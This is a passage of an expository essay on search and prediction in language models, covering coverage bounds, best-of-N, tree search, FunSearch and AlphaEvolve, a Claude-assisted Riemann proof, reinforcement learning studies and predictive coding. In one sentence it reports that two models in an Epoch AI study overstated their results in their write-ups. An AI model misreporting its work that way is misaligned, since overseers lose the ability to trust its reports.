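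Cov_N = Pr[ π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N ]

Cov_N is the share of the data's answers to which the model gives a probability at least N times lower than the data does, so lower is better. Suppose the data contain one answer to each question, and the model gives that answer a probability of 1/1,000 on 3 percent of the questions and 1/2 on the rest. Then Cov₁₀₀ is 3 percent, and Cov₂₀₀₀ is zero.

If a model has a good coverage profile for the answers of any reference policy on a task, best-of-N sampling from the model succeeds at least almost as often as that policy. Specifically, if Cov_M is at most one half and N is at least 2M ln(1/ε), best-of-N falls short of the policy's success rate by at most Cov_M + ε. For example, if M = 100, ε = 1 percent and Cov₁₀₀ = 3 percent, 922 samples are enough to keep the shortfall to at most 4 percentage points.

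It is also necessary, because for any model and any N there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference policy by at least half of Cov_2N. Chen and colleagues construct this task by rewarding only the answers that the model makes at least 2N times less probable than the reference policy does. One sample from the model is therefore at most 1/(2N) as likely to find a rewarded answer as one from the reference policy, so N samples are at most half as likely to find one. This bound applies to the worst task for a given model. On tasks that accept any reasoning ending in the right answer, a model can succeed even if it gives each particular chain of reasoning very little probability.

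### Why training improves coverage faster than loss

The log loss and the coverage profile both depend on the ratio π/π̂. The extra loss from using the wrong probabilities, KL(π‖π̂), is the average logarithm of that ratio, whereas the coverage profile is how often the ratio reaches N. A low average limits how often the ratio can be high:

Cov_N ≤ KL / (ln N − 1)

This guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. KL divergence adds up over a text, so it tends to grow with length. If the KL divergence is 10 nats (14.4 bits), bringing the bound down to 1 percent takes more than 10⁴³⁴ samples.

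Coverage can be good even when the loss is very high. Suppose an answer occurs in one text in 10,000, and a training set of 1,000 texts doesn't include it. A model fitted exactly to that set gives the answer a probability of zero. Its expected loss on new text is therefore infinite, but it leaves only 0.01 percent of the data uncovered.

Chen and colleagues prove that training on log loss favours coverage more generally. Whenever a model gives a training text less than 1/N of its true probability, it scores at least log N lower on that text than the true distribution does. The model can only offset this by giving other training texts more than their true probability, and with enough data no available model is likely to gain much that way. Training selects the model with the highest total score, so that model can't leave many texts uncovered. The argument doesn't depend on how far a probability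 falls below that threshold, so a few enormous errors don't invalidate the result.

The bound on Cov_N has two parts. The first shrinks as the amount of data or N grows. The second depends only on the data and on a very coarse measure of how much the available models differ. Neither depends explicitly on the length of the text. The proof assumes that one of the available models matches the data exactly and that training finds the best-fitting one. The paper also shows that, for a simple kind of model, ordinary step-by-step training can still do worse on longer texts, and that rescaling the steps removes this problem.

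They tested the effect of length with small transformers that learned to write paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and goal. In 5 percent of the graphs, half of these layers required a choice between two nodes, by a rule too hard for the model to learn. KL grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile at the end of training did not change with length. A rough calculation explains both results. A model that guesses at these choices gives the right path a probability 16 times too low with 8 layers and 4,096 times too low with 24, but the uncovered graphs are the same 5 percent in both cases.

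### When loss improves and coverage gets worse

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues found that further training can reduce coverage. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data accepted one. In 90 percent of the graphs, the correct node at each of the two choices had an odd number if its layer's number was odd and an even number if it was even. In the other 10 percent, this rule was reversed. The model's earlier training had included both kinds of graph equally often. Telling them apart required a calculation over half of the nodes, which was too hard for the model to learn.

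As training continued, KL kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse because the model put more and more of its probability on the common rule. Suppose an early version gives the path for each rule a probability of 0.5, and a later version gives the common rule's path 0.9 and the other's 0.1. The loss falls from 1 bit to 0.47, and the success rate with one sample rises from 50 to 82 percent. But with ten samples, the early version succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and the later one 96.5 percent. The version with the higher loss is therefore better for a developer who plans to sample many times.

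Nobody can measure coverage directly on ordinary text, because the text's true probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues instead suggest a tournament between saved versions of a model. A program compares each version with every other version, counting the test texts to which the other version gives at least N times as high a probability. Each version's score is its highest count, and the program picks the version with the lowest score. In the graph experiment, versions chosen this way were better for repeated sampling than those chosen for having the lowest loss.

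The theory guarantees coverage only of answers in the data. If a tenth of those answers are correct, a model that covers the data well will find a correct one with about ten times as many samples as it would need if all of them were correct. If none are correct, as with a cure for Alzheimer's, the theory doesn't guarantee that the model will find one, and success depends on how well the model generalizes.

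### Letting a program choose what to extend

Best-of-N starts over for every sample, even if a failed attempt began well. A tree search can keep the good beginning. The model proposes next steps, and another program records the partial solutions and chooses which to extend.

*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu et al., 2025) compares several such methods on the Game of 24, which is Countdown with four numbers and a target of 24. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a single chain of thought solved 17 percent of 100 games. Best-of-N solved 27 percent in 20 search steps, and beam search solved 35 percent in 124. A depth-first program with no language model solved all 100 in 1,623 steps.

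The model narrowed the search but also lost solutions, because it proposed only a few next steps at each point and sometimes left out the ones that worked. Searching further from the wrong steps can't recover the right one. Lin and colleagues avoid this with a program that tries the model's suggestions first and then every other legal step. It will eventually find a solution, and good suggestions still save time. For a game this small, though, 1,623 steps of arithmetic take far less computation than a few calls to a large model.

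Calls to the model use most of the compute, so *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) compared methods under a limit on the number of calls. It adapted Levin tree search, in which the amount of searching depends on the policy's log loss on the solution. The search builds solutions from thoughts, each a single move or short piece of reasoning. To extend a partial solution, the program samples up to three next thoughts from the model and removes duplicates. The model returns probabilities along with the text, so using them to guide the search takes no extra calls. The depth-first search used for comparison usually needed another call to judge each thought.

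On PrOntoQA, a set of multi-step logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 70.4 percent right with Levin tree search and 49.0 percent with depth-first search. Depth-first search tends to stay with a first step that looked only slightly better than the alternative. On two-step Blocksworld problems, the model got 33.3 percent right with Levin tree search and 20.0 percent with depth-first search. On twelve-step problems, it got 6.5 percent and zero. A model with 3 billion parameters solved none of the ten-step or twelve-step Blocksworld problems with either method. A better search order can't make up for a model that gives the right steps almost no probability.

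The bound on the search guarantees less here than it does for a puzzle with a goal check. It applies only to the tree built from the model's samples, which may not contain a solution. It also limits only the time needed to reach a finished answer, right or wrong, because the program stops at the first one without checking it. A verifier would let the search continue after a wrong answer.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

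Evolutionary methods use the results of one round of sampling to write the prompts for the next. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied one such method, FunSearch, to the cap set problem. In eight dimensions, the problem concerns 6,561 points, each a list of eight digits from 0 to 2. The aim is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. There are about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets of points.

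FunSearch looks for a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed routine then adds points in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The loop runs as follows:

1. The system puts two earlier versions of the priority program in a prompt, the better one last, and the language model writes a new version.
2. An evaluator runs the new program and counts the points in the set it produces. It discards programs that fail or take too long.
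3. A database stores the rest in separate populations. High-scoring programs are more likely to appear in later prompts. From time to time, the system deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts them with programs from the better half.
4. The system selects two programs from one population for the next prompt, and the loop repeats, often for a million samples or more.

The system found a set of 512 points, larger than the previous record of 496. Only 4 of 140 runs found it. The language model's parameters didn't change during the search, so all the improvement came from what the system put in the prompts.

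AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. The model proposes edits to a program that can be hundreds of lines long. Evaluators test the edited program, starting with easy tests to spend little computation on bad candidates. A database stores a varied set of promising programs, which later prompts include along with their scores. Thousands of samples are often enough because the models are stronger and the prompts contain more information.

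AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that itself searches numerically for multiplication schemes. When the researchers turned off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results got worse.

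Selecting in rounds can contribute far more information than selecting once. Keeping the best of 200 samples adds at most 7.6 bits. If a program draws ten samples, builds on the best one and repeats this for 20 rounds, it can add up to 66 bits with the same number of samples, which is enough for the example with 10²⁰ paths. But the scores must show which unfinished candidates are worth building on. The size of a cap set gives some indication of this, but a wrong guess at the input to a cryptographic hash gives none.

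### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies a very precise estimate of how many primes are below any given number. The proof also covers a generalization to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

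Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of computer-checkable Lean code. In an independent check reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second checking program, written independently of Lean's own, found no errors. The Lean community also certified the proof. These checks establish that the theorem is true, but Torres (2026) points out in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that they do not explain the proof.

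The public account of how they found it comes mainly from Alpöge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of it. The timeline starts on October 6 with a related result that OpenAI had announced and ends on November 16. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a situation where something similar might work. Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line".

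Alpöge gives one example of Claude's contribution. Sergei Stepanov's argument for an analogous problem about functions relies on counting some zeros several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting, so the new proof imitates it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. This was a choice of strategy, so Claude did more than carry out Alpöge's plan.

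It is harder to say how much of the search Claude could have done alone. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it produced a related new result that mathematicians examined and Lean checked. The later success involved an expert guide, a new idea from OpenAI, and perhaps a stronger model, so comparing the two attempts doesn't isolate the effect of the guide. Torres also summarizes a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Not every new result, then, requires an expert guide.

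### An unseen training method

The results were much less impressive in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training AI systems that would match a method people had recently developed. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Neither model had seen the human method, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

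This task shows the effect of expensive checking, though a single task doesn't show that models can't invent training methods. To test a training idea, someone has to train a network with it. If each test cost 20 dollars, 4,000 dollars would pay for 200 tests, and choosing the best of 200 ideas adds at most 7.6 bits. Training runs also vary by chance, so an idea can look better than it is. Lean, in contrast, can check a proof step for very little money and with almost no risk of accepting a wrong one.

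### The predictor, the verifier and the guide

In best-of-N and the evolutionary systems, the whole system does the searching. The model generates candidates, the verifier evaluates them, and a program uses the results to decide what to keep or try next. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge made some of these decisions and Claude made others, probably many of them in its written reasoning.

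The predictor makes good candidates probable enough to find. FunSearch could not have worked with random strings of characters, since almost none of them are programs. The verifier makes it possible to use a predictor that is usually wrong. A human guide can narrow the search before it starts. An expert who picks the one workable approach out of a thousand narrows it by about 10 bits. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether an unfinished approach is promising, so the model or the guide has to judge that.

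People also do some of this work when they set up a problem. The FunSearch researchers wrote the routine that turns priorities into a cap set and chose how to score the set, so the model did not have to decide what counted as a good result.

Many problems have no quick and reliable check. Wang and colleagues contrast programs, which a computer can run on test cases, with poetry, where choosing the best of many attempts is itself hard. Even a small error rate in the verifier can make best-of-N unreliable. Suppose one answer in a thousand is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Then only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are correct, and drawing more samples doesn't raise that share. If the verifier gives scores, picking the highest-scoring answer from many samples also favours answers that the verifier overrates.

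Brown, Juravsky and colleagues saw this limit on mathematics problems. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer to over 95 percent of the problems. But when the researchers chose among the samples by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". That seems plausible where tests take little time or money. For a new drug or an economic policy, a test may take years, and generating a million candidates helps little if people can try only ten. In such fields, the quality of a model's first few guesses matters more.

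Claude and the GPT models also had reinforcement learning, which can change how their probability is spread over possible answers, so their successes aren't evidence about next-token prediction alone. *Large Language Monkeys* reports more direct evidence from Pythia, a family of base models. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27 percent of the mathematics problems with one sample per problem. With 10,000 samples per problem, it got at least one correct final answer on 57 percent of the problems. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since the answers are short. Lucky guesses are much less likely on competition programming problems, and none of the Pythia models solved any of those with 10,000 attempts per problem.

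## What reinforcement learning adds to a trained predictor

The strongest problem solvers of 2026 were trained with both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, so their success could come from either stage. If they had already learned to solve hard problems from text, and reinforcement learning only made them do so more often, most of the credit belongs to next-token prediction. Less of it does if reinforcement learning produced methods that the predictor lacked.

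### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this training in unusual detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek turned its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into a reasoning model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it worked examples of reasoning. In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program checked the final answers, or ran the model's code on test cases, and rewarded correct attempts. It also rewarded attempts that separated the reasoning from the answer in a fixed format, but it didn't judge the reasoning itself.

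The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its score is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of attempts with positive scores more probable and those of attempts with negative scores less probable. If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

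A round of reinforcement learning begins much like best-of-N sampling, but it then changes the model's parameters so that its first attempt at a problem is more likely to resemble the successful ones. This is amortised search in which the model learns from its own successful attempts.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealized round of reinforcement learning. The round multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(ηr), where r is the answer's reward and η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With η = 1 and a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. A model that starts with a one in a thousand chance of answering correctly reaches 96 percent after ten rounds. Real training is slower because it can only reward answers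 that the model writes. When each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, 16 attempts produce a correct answer only 1.6 percent of the time.

R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during reinforcement learning. If the base model had been equally likely to solve every problem, it could have done about as well with nine samples per problem and a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answers. It would have needed more samples if its chances varied between problems. During training, R1-Zero's answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. These results show that the training worked, but not how much of the ability the base model already had.

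### Three claims about the base model

People who say the ability was "already there" may mean that the base model can produce a solution at all, that it can do so with a practical amount of compute, or that it does so reliably.

The first claim is almost always true but uninformative. A language model gives every token some probability, so every possible text has some probability too, including every correct proof. The only exception is when sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. The second claim depends on how many samples a solution takes and whether anyone can recognize it. If the model has one chance in 200 of success per sample, it needs 200 samples on average, which is practical for a short problem with a verifier. At one chance in 10¹², sampling is impractical. The third claim is about success on a single attempt, which matters most when there is no verifier.

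Raising a success rate from 1 in 200 to 90 percent changes only the third claim, while raising it from 1 in 10¹² also changes the second. With a starting rate that low, it would be misleading to say that the base model could already solve the problem. The disagreement is mainly about the second claim, since nobody disputes that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable.

### When base models overtake their trained versions

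Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. For mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. With 128 attempts on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more than its trained version.

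In another experiment, a model's accuracy on its training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during reinforcement learning, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Next-token training similarly reduced coverage in the experiment on graphs with a common and a rare rule, as the model assigned more and more probability to the common rule.

Lucky guesses don't explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing. However, the programming comparisons started from models that already had some further training.

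They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already likely under the base model. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the tokens of a text on average. On two competition problems, the base model predicted the trained model's answers about as well as it predicted the more predictable of its own answers. But a few tokens can be decisive and barely change the average. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, three tokens that each add 10 bits of loss raise the average by only 0.03 bits per token, yet they make the whole answer about a billion times less likely.

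One comparison in the paper favours prediction more directly. A small model was trained to predict reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a method called distillation, and it solved more problems than its base model however many attempts the two were given. Distillation is still next-token training, but on better text. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the effects of the two stages are hard to separate here too.

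### Better sampling from the same predictor

If the base model can often produce a good answer, a better way of sampling might find it without any training or verifier. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by favouring answers that have a high probability as a whole under the base model. Their method samples each complete answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is its probability under the base model and α = 4 in the main experiments.

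Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with A 40 percent of the time and always continues it the same way. It starts with B 60 percent of the time, followed by one of three equally likely continuations. The answer that starts with A has a probability of 40 percent, and each of the others has 20 percent. With α = 2, these probabilities are squared, so sampling whole answers picks A with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57 percent. Squaring only the first-token probabilities gives A 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31 percent. The results differ because only the first calculation accounts for how B's 60 percent is split among three answers.

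Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate this distribution. The program writes a block of tokens, picks a random earlier position, has the model rewrite everything from there, and keeps the new version with a probability that depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the two versions. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block. This is a search that uses the predictor's own probabilities in place of a verifier.

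The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent correct with one final answer. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sampling from p⁴ | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

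On these tests, the new sampling method came close to reinforcement learning or beat it. But sampling at a low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of the trained model's gain in mathematics, so much of the training's effect here was to make the model less random. The new method also generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster with similar accuracy.

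The gain largely disappears on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, sampling from p⁴ did no better overall than always taking the most likely token. This may be partly due to the sampler, which more often ran out of space or got stuck repeating itself.

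Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35 percent of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5 percent, although the trained model uses the word often. The benefit comes from stopping to check at the right moment. In one solution, the base model was about to move on after adding two totals, and the substituted "Wait" led it to check for double counting.

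Changing four percent of the tokens in an answer of about 6,200 tokens means making some 250 substitutions. If the base model had a one-in-three chance of making each substitution itself, it would make all of them once in 10¹¹⁹ attempts. Most of the substitutions only changed the wording, so many other versions would have worked as well. Still, a model can be capable of writing nearly every sentence of a solution and rarely produce the whole solution.

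### Which base models already backtrack

Reinforcement learning can strengthen checking and backtracking only if the model already does them sometimes. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) compares two base models with 3 billion parameters that were given the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Both started at a similar low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60 percent and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent. Before the training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from failed attempts fairly often, while Llama hardly did.

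To test whether this caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama on Countdown solutions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included backtracking. Llama then improved as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. Training on examples with the same habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Training on filler text of the same length did not, so having more room to write was not enough.

Llama also caught up after further next-token training on mathematical web pages chosen and processed to emphasize these habits. Prediction therefore matters even if the rewards produce most of the visible improvement, because training on text in which people check and revise their work gives reinforcement learning habits to select. Size alone doesn't guarantee these habits. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger base model, generally showed them more often than the small Llama but less often than Qwen, and it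 still rarely backtracked. Gandhi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to the two small models, on one game, so the effect of these habits on larger models is less certain.

### Problems the base model never solved

Yue and colleagues measured a net fall in coverage, which could hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all of 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Chance can explain part of this. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, and the same model may then solve it in a second set of 256.

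Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more training on that problem can't make it newly solvable and can only make the model's answers more alike. Training on the failed problems raised the share solved in 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests. DeepSeek's method would have scored all those failed attempts zero, but Chen and colleagues penalized wrong answers even when there was no right one, which leaves more probability for approaches the model has not tried.

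They then built a method that gives most of the weight to such problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it raised the number solved in 256 attempts from 16 to 19, while a standard method lowered it to 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the loss of coverage comes partly from how people train models and isn't inevitable. Standard training also went on too long. On two other tests, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and lowered the share solved in 256 attempts from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

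Longer training can instead extend what a model can solve, when the problems and method suit it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a project called ProRL in which prolonged reinforcement learning kept producing such gains on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar problems, but the gains levelled off on others. Chen and colleagues trained for 140 steps and Zhang and colleagues used a model from step 460, whereas R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps. Short experiments on small models may therefore underestimate what the leading companies' training adds.

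*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It finds that a model's internal representations change little during reinforcement learning, so the model keeps relying on features it learned from text and improves mostly on easy problems. It can learn to solve hard problems, but it forgets how to solve some easy ones in the process. Coverage on a given test then rises or falls depending on whether the gains or the losses are larger.

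In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) draw a firmer conclusion from a model with a billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one attempt per problem, and the share of problems it solved within 256 attempts from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. They say this proves that the model already had the knowledge before reinforcement learning. The initial 94.5 percent supports their claim, but the rise to 96.9 percent does not, because a model that only became more consistent on problems it could already solve would not solve additional ones. Their better evidence is that classifiers reading the model's internal activations could detect reasoning mistakes about equally well throughout training.

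### Combining steps into new methods

In ordinary language models, researchers can't tell whether a new method was absent from the training text or just rare. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by building an artificial language and training a small transformer on it from scratch. The language has rules for replacing groups of letters, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". Predicting text in this language taught the model to apply one rule at a time. The model then had to shrink a long word to a single letter, and it was rewarded only for reaching the right letter in the required format.

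Each answer could have at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. On the two hardest of five levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a" instead of going through "bc". Its original training text contained no such shortcuts.

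Training the model to predict its own successful attempts worked less well than reinforcement learning. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. This method teaches the model to copy everything in a successful attempt, including wrong steps that happen not to spoil the result. Reinforcement learning also makes steps less likely if they are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones, which filters out many invalid shortcuts.

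The original text also mattered, because useful shortcuts appeared only if it included replacements that shortened a word several times in a row. When such replacements were equally frequent but more scattered, the model did much worse. In a second experiment, the researchers taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one step at a time and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned valid shortcuts and, in 7 of 9 cases, correctly used one that it had never needed in training.

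The limit on length makes these results less dramatic, because with more room the base model might have solved the same problems one rule at a time. The new ability is therefore to do several steps at once. But the experiment is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only chooses among complete solutions that the base model already writes at a usable rate. Suppose a hard problem needs four shortcuts and the model uses each with a probability of 1 percent. It will solve the problem about once in 100 million attempts. If training on easier problems that need only one shortcut raises each probability to 50 percent, the model will solve the hard problem about once in 16 attempts.

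*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with standard methods may never get started without easier problems, because the model never solves the problems that most need a new approach and so has no successful attempts to learn from.

### Coverage collapse and resets

Reinforcement learning can make a model much less likely to find the best answer during training, even if the base model often finds it. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to find a best answer. They construct a case of what they call coverage collapse. The base model needs at most six samples on average, so best-of-N would find the best answer with a handful. Training with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which DeepSeek's method descends, makes the best answer exponentially rare before the model recovers, while the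 average reward rises throughout.

This happens because training strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 10 percent, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 80 percent, and a bad answer has a reward of 0 and a probability of 10 percent. The average reward is 0.82. The best answer exceeds it by 0.18 and the decent one by 0.08, but weighting these by probability gives 0.018 and 0.064. The decent answer therefore gains strength more than three times as fast, and the best answer's probability falls, which makes its recovery slower.

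Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that the penalty doesn't prevent the collapse. A strong penalty keeps the model from improving much, while a penalty weak enough to allow a large improvement takes effect only after the best answer has become very rare.

Their solution is to keep the penalty strong but regularly replace the reference with the latest version of the model. Each stage then allows only a small, safe change, and the changes add up. If C is the base model's average number of samples per best answer, and training solves each stage accurately enough, the average reward after T stages falls short of the maximum by at most

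ln(2C) / (ηT)

With C = 1,000, η = 1 and 100 stages, the shortfall is at most 0.076. For most questions, every intermediate version of the model gives the best answers at least half the probability that the base model gave them. DeepSeek had already used such resets, replacing R1-Zero's reference model every 400 steps.

The full guarantees apply to simplified models in which training adjusts only how the model uses a fixed set of features. That may be a fair approximation if representations change as little as *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* reports. The link to the losses that Yue and colleagues measured is less certain, because their rewards only marked answers right or wrong. With such rewards, the average reward on a single question equals the probability of a correct answer, so one can't rise while the other falls. Coverage can still fall when a model trains on many questions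 at once, since learning one may interfere with another, but the example with a decent answer and a best one doesn't explain that.

Even with resets, training still depends on the base model. The number of stages grows only with the logarithm of C, but the number of samples the guarantee requires grows in proportion to C. If a base model needs a trillion samples to find one good answer, training on that problem alone is impractical with or without resets.

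## The brain as a predictor

According to the theory of predictive processing, the human brain, like a language model, learns by prediction, constantly guessing its sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, human reasoning is an example of what a predictor can do, and calling a language model a mere predictor tells us little about its limits. The strength of this comparison depends on what the theory means by prediction and whether the brain does anything besides predict.

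### Predictions down, errors up

The visual part of the brain works in stages. Early areas respond to small details such as edges, later areas respond to larger patterns, and connections run between them in both directions. In 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that the downward connections carry predictions and the upward ones carry errors. Their model, known as predictive coding, runs in a loop:

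1. Each level keeps an estimate of what is in its part of the image, and uses it to predict the activity of the level below.
2. The lower level subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends up only the difference.
3. The higher level adjusts its estimate to make the difference smaller, and the exchange continues until the estimates settle.
4. Over many images, the connections change strength so that similar images cause smaller errors.

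Some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short line but much less when the line extends beyond the small region they respond to. Rao and Ballard used a three-level network, trained on patches of five natural images, to explain this effect. In the model, 28 of 32 error neurons behaved the same way. Lines in natural images are usually long, so the upper level predicts a long line well and leaves little error, whereas a short, isolated line is unexpected. When the researchers removed the downward predictions, only 5 neurons still showed the effect.

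The upper level mostly predicts what the level below is registering now, whereas a language model predicts the next token. Evidence for the circuit therefore doesn't necessarily show that the brain forecasts what comes next.

The brain should also trust some errors more than others. Later versions of the theory weight each error by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the signal. Suppose you expect a cup to be 40 cm away, give or take 2 cm, and your eyes put it at 46 cm. In good light, your eyes are accurate to 1 cm. The precisions are 1/4 for the expectation and 1 for the eyes, so the eyes get four-fifths of the weight and the estimate moves to 44.8 cm. In dim light, your eyes are accurate only to 4 cm, so they get one-fifth of the weight and the estimate moves only to 41.2 cm. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry* (Shipp, 2024) describes the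 classes of neuron that such a circuit needs. Some handle predictions, some produce errors, and "precision" neurons control how strong the errors are.

### From a circuit to a theory of everything the brain does

*Whatever next?* (2013), by the philosopher Andy Clark, opens with the much larger claim that brains are "essentially prediction machines", and that perception and action both serve to match input with expectation. The neuroscientist Karl Friston goes further and derives perception, action and learning from one quantity, free energy.

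Free energy builds on surprise, which is another name for log loss. Computing surprise exactly means adding up every possible cause of an observation, which is usually impossible. As Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, explains, an organism can't measure its surprise but can measure its free energy, which is never lower. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives the formula in two equivalent forms:

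F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E[log p(o | s)]

Here o is the observation, s is its hidden cause, q is the brain's current belief about the cause, and E is an average over that belief. In the first form, F is surprise plus a measure of how wrong q is. The second form contains only things the brain could have: its belief, its prior expectations, and how probable each cause makes the observation.

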